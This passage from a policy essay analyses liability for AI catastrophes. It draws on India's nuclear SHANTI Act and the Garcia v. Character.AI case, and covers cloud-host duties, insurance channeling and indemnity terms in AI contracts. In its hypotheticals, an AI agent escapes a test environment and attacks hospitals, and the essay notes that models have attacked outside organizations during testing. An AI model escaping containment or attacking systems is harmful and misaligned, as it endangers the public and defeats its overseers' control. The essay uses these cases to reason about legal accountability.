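India tried a different rule. Its 2010 liability law made the operator compensate victims regardless of fault, up to 15 billion rupees (about $160 million) for a power reactor, and then gave it a right of recourse. Toppo (2025), in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, lists three grounds for recourse: a contract that provided for it, the supply of defective equipment or materials, and an act intended to cause damage. The Paris Convention has close equivalents of the first and third, but not the second.

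India had reasons to want suppliers to bear some liability for nuclear accidents. Victims of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal had received little compensation after long delays. The Indian state controlled all the country's nuclear operators, and Abraham notes that foreign suppliers were likely to have far more money than those operators.

Foreign companies disliked the law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes suppliers' exposure as open-ended and as a key reason for foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the Indian market. ThePrint called the right of recourse a "big stumbling block" for private companies. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, still began building more reactors at Kudankulam in southern India in 2017.

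Parliament replaced the law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier, such as the maker of a defective valve, only if their contract expressly says so or if someone caused the accident on purpose. Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act* says this effectively brings India into line with the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, an international nuclear treaty.

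Suppliers have shown interest since then. An American industry delegation visited India in 2026, and in August a trade group was preparing a joint submission on the draft rules, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). But the government had granted no private nuclear licenses by July 23, because it was still drafting those rules (webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026)). The Act also lets private companies own and run Indian reactors for the first time, so it would be hard to tell how much of any later investment resulted from protecting suppliers.

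Critics think India gave up too much. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that the old right of recourse gave suppliers a critical incentive for safety because they knew they might have to pay. This is plausible but hard to test, since the old law kept many suppliers out of the market.

India has other ways to make suppliers careful, so it doesn't rely only on the operator's judgment of its supplier. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reports that the draft rules would allow a foreign reactor design to be licensed only if the regulator in its country of origin has approved it and a reactor of that design is already operating.

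Retired civil servants and scientists have also asked India's Supreme Court to strike down parts of the Act, including the suppliers' exemption and the caps on liability. Their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, cited an earlier ruling that a company running a hazardous industry has absolute and unlimited liability for accidents. Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant said at a hearing on August 17, 2026, that the caps would not stop a court from awarding "fair and just compensation". The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026) reports that he also said Parliament had passed the law to bring in investment. His remarks were not a judgment and did not settle whether a court could make a supplier pay.

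India's experience suggests that liability can drive suppliers away, which harms a country that needs what they sell. But chip and cloud companies already supply AI developers on a huge scale without special immunity, so they don't need it to enter the market. They might need it to stay if a legislature made them strictly liable for catastrophes.

### Chip makers

The argument about losing control applies well to chip makers. A company that sells a processor can't control whether the buyer uses it to predict the weather or to train a model that can hack. The same chip can do both, so the maker can't make it safer by leaving out the dangerous part. Chip makers also know less about how their product will be used than nuclear valve makers, who know that their valves are going into a reactor.

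A chip could still have a flaw in its arithmetic that made the water-treatment assistant calculate the wrong dose, and the residents would then have an ordinary claim over a faulty component. Chip makers already face such claims, and the size of the harm is no obvious reason to abolish them. The developer can test for some faults, but it can't inspect a processor's design as well as the chip maker can.

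The harder cases involve knowledge or continuing control. A chip maker might sell thousands of processors to a buyer it knows is planning cyberattacks. Or a government might require chips that the manufacturer can disable remotely. The manufacturer would then keep some control after delivery and could be negligent in using it. A sensible shield would protect the sale of a sound, general-purpose chip and leave both cases to ordinary law.

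Companies that sell training data also lose control of it on delivery. But a developer can't read billions of documents, so it has to trust the seller's promise to have removed, for example, instructions for making pathogens. If the seller knew the promise was false, immunity would protect the one company that could easily have prevented the harm.

### Cloud hosts as possible operators

A cloud provider keeps the chips in its own building, supplies the electricity and network connection, and charges the customer by the hour. It can usually disconnect a customer within minutes.

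A data center owner looks more like a reactor operator than a valve maker. Channeling liability to nuclear operators works partly because they have a fixed site and physical custody, and a data center provides more of both than anything else in the AI supply chain. A regulator could license and inspect data centers, require their owners to have insurance, and know where to find those owners after an accident.

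But a cloud host has less control than a reactor operator over how its equipment is used. The operator decides how to run the reactor, while the host rents out machines and may not know what its customers are doing with them. Customers often encrypt their data, and many have good reasons to, such as protecting patients' records. A host can see that a customer is using 10,000 chips and still be unable to tell whether the model running on them is designing drugs or hacking into a bank.

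The host's best precaution is therefore to cut off a customer when there is a clear sign of danger. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test environment and begins attacking hospitals, and one of the hospitals traces the attack to a data center and calls the host. In this invented example, disconnecting the developer would cost the host $1 million in refunds, while ignoring the call would carry a 10% chance of a $500 million disaster. Disconnecting is clearly worth it, because it prevents $50 million in expected harm. But a host that nobody can sue would save $1 million by doing nothing, though it would risk its reputation.

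This is a reason to make a host liable if it fails to respond reasonably to a credible warning, but not to make it strictly liable for everything its customers do. A strictly liable host would want to inspect every customer's work and might refuse small developers that couldn't provide an indemnity. It would also have reason to disconnect customers too readily. If the host wrongly shut down the water-treatment assistant, a city could lose control of its dosing equipment, so the law should also protect a host that suspends a customer in good faith.

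A duty to act on warnings would help with open models too. When an anonymous attacker rents machines to run one, the host can stop the attacker even though the developer can't. A host that checks its customers' identities before renting out thousands of chips could also help police find the attacker. Hosts couldn't do anything about someone who runs the model at home.

Many cloud companies rent out machines and also sell access to other companies' models through their own services, with their own filters and contracts. A cloud company that does this chooses which models to offer and can screen requests, so it is a deployer as well as a supplier. A shield for suppliers should not protect it in its role as a deployer.

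### Suppliers that own part of the developer

A supplier that has invested in its customer is also not truly independent of it. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received large equity stakes or rights to share revenue, along with some rights to be consulted and some control. The developers had committed to spending much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services.

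These commitments weaken the Harvard report's argument that buyers will choose careful suppliers. A developer that has promised to spend billions of dollars with one cloud company can't easily switch if it dislikes that company's security. Even without such a commitment, it would have few alternatives, because only a handful of companies can provide enough computing to train a frontier model.

They also change the argument about fairness. A valve maker earns the same amount however much electricity the reactor sells, but a cloud company with a share of the developer's revenue earns more as people use the model more, including for risky purposes. The cloud company may also be able to influence safety decisions. However, the commission's staff were concerned with competition and did not study who should pay for accidents.

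Profit alone is a weak reason for liability. Shareholders don't normally pay a company's debts, and investors would be much less willing to fund developers if they did. Control is a better reason, and under the ARCH Act it is the test for removing a cloud provider's exemption. A minority stake would probably not meet that test, but a right to approve releases might.

When one company owns the whole supply chain, as Google sometimes does, no outside supplier needs protecting. A shield from liability should depend on what a company did in each case. Otherwise, a developer could move its data centers into a subsidiary and keep most of its assets there, out of victims' reach.

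### Google and Character.AI

An American court considered some of these questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued both the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app, Character.AI, died by suicide.

Google had closer ties to Character.AI than a typical cloud host has to its customers. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Character.AI began inside Google before becoming a separate company. Google later licensed Character.AI's technology, rehired key engineers and provided the company with cloud services. The lawsuit therefore accused Google of being a "component part manufacturer", like a company that makes brakes for another company's cars.

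Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Garcia had not identified any Google part in the app or shown that Google had substantially participated in building one in. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let this and most of the other claims go ahead (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). She relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided technical infrastructure essential to developing and running it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product*.

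At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had made any part of the app. Google told the legal news service Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for "supplying the digital infrastructure" behind the app.

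Bergman's description makes the ruling sound broader than it was. Garcia had also alleged that Google invented the underlying model and helped to integrate its own models into the app. A company that only rented out servers could point out that it did neither. No higher court will clarify the ruling's scope in this case, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

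The case concerned a single death rather than a catastrophe, but it shows the danger of defining a supplier's exemption by industry. If a law had made "cloud providers" immune, Google could have claimed immunity for everything it did for Character.AI, including its alleged work on the model. An exemption that covered only cloud *services* would have let that part of the claim proceed. The court would still have had to separate hosting from designing, which could take months of evidence, so a shield would save less than its supporters expect.

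### One policy for everyone in the chain

Economic channeling would be a middle option between giving suppliers full immunity and leaving them fully exposed. Any party in the AI supply chain could still be held liable, but the developer's insurance policy would pay the damages.

To make this work, a law would have to require more than ordinary insurance contracts provide. The policy would have to cover anyone legally responsible for an accident involving the model, named or not. The developer would have to buy it before training begins, since models have already attacked outside organizations during testing. The insurer would also have to give up most of its rights to recover money from the parties it covers, because otherwise suppliers would still need their own policies.

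Giving up all of those rights would bring back the problem with the American nuclear rule. The cloud host that ignored the 2 a.m. phone call would lose in court, but the developer's insurer would pay its damages. A compromise is to let the insurer recover a limited amount from a party that ignored a warning or broke a safety condition. Suppose the disaster costs $500 million and a court holds the host responsible for 40%, or $200 million. The insurer would pay the victims in full, and the host would then repay the insurer a quarter of its share, or $50 million. At a 10% chance of disaster, the host would expect to lose $5 million by ignoring the call, more than the $1 million it would cost to act.

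Deciding whom to cover is harder. A reactor has a limited number of suppliers, and an insurer can identify them. A frontier developer might have a few chip and cloud suppliers but a million customers, and its premium would depend on how carefully all of them behaved. Insurers might agree to cover the suppliers and any deployers that register dangerous uses and follow the safety instructions. With open weights, the policy would have to cover everyone who downloaded the model, and probably few insurers would sell it at an affordable price.

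Even if an insurer did cover the whole chain, all the companies would share one limit. If the developer bought $10 billion of cover and the accident cost $30 billion, the policy would pay at most $10 billion, however many companies victims could sue. Unless the law capped everyone's combined liability, as American nuclear law does, victims could claim the other $20 billion from any company at fault, including a rich cloud company. Suppliers would then need some insurance of their own for the largest accidents, but victims would have a better chance of being paid.

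Suppliers could also contribute to a common fund, as American law already requires of nuclear suppliers in one situation. If an accident abroad obliges the United States to pay into the international fund created by the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, American suppliers must cover the cost. Each supplier's share depends on what it sold, how much it sold and how hazardous the goods were. Faure and Vanden Borre put the total American contribution at roughly $65 million to $164 million in 2008, depending on which other countries joined.

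A similar AI fund could pay victims once the developer's insurance ran out. It would charge chip and cloud companies only after a catastrophe, based on how much computing they had supplied for frontier models. A charge based only on sales would do little to reward careful suppliers, so the formula could lower the share of cloud companies that check large customers' identities and can quickly cut off a dangerous model.

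### What AI contracts do now

AI companies' ordinary contracts allocate costs differently. In the standard business terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property rights. Neither made a similar promise about physical injuries or damaged infrastructure. The customer that built the water-treatment assistant would therefore have had more protection against a copyright claim than against claims from residents poisoned by their water.

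Customers gave broader indemnities in return. OpenAI's customers had to cover third-party claims related to the applications they built, the content they supplied and any use that broke the rules. Anthropic's customers had to cover claims related to their inputs and to prohibited uses. Both companies also capped most other claims between themselves and their customers at the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

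Suppose the assistant's maker paid OpenAI $600,000 a year, and the residents won $2 billion from the maker because the model had miscalculated doses. Under those terms, the maker could generally recover no more than $600,000 from OpenAI. If the residents sued OpenAI instead, OpenAI could ask the maker to reimburse it because the claim related to the maker's application. The contract would therefore assign most of the loss to the maker, even though the maker would go bankrupt long before paying it. The residents could still sue OpenAI, because they never signed the contract.

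Cloud contracts are similar. Amazon Web Services' 2025 standard customer agreement required customers to indemnify Amazon against third-party claims over the customers' use of its services, and limited Amazon's liability to a year's payments for the service concerned. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts and may get better terms, but most of these contracts are secret.

An indemnity from a developer to its cloud host is compatible with economic channeling, because it moves the cost toward the developer. Clauses that make customers reimburse developers move the cost away from the developer, and the ARCH Act would void them for catastrophic harm. But the Act's ban protects customers only from indemnifying frontier developers, and a customer that gets the same model through a cloud company may owe the indemnity to that company instead. To keep the cost of a catastrophe away from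 small deployers, a legislature would have to extend the ban to cloud companies that resell models.
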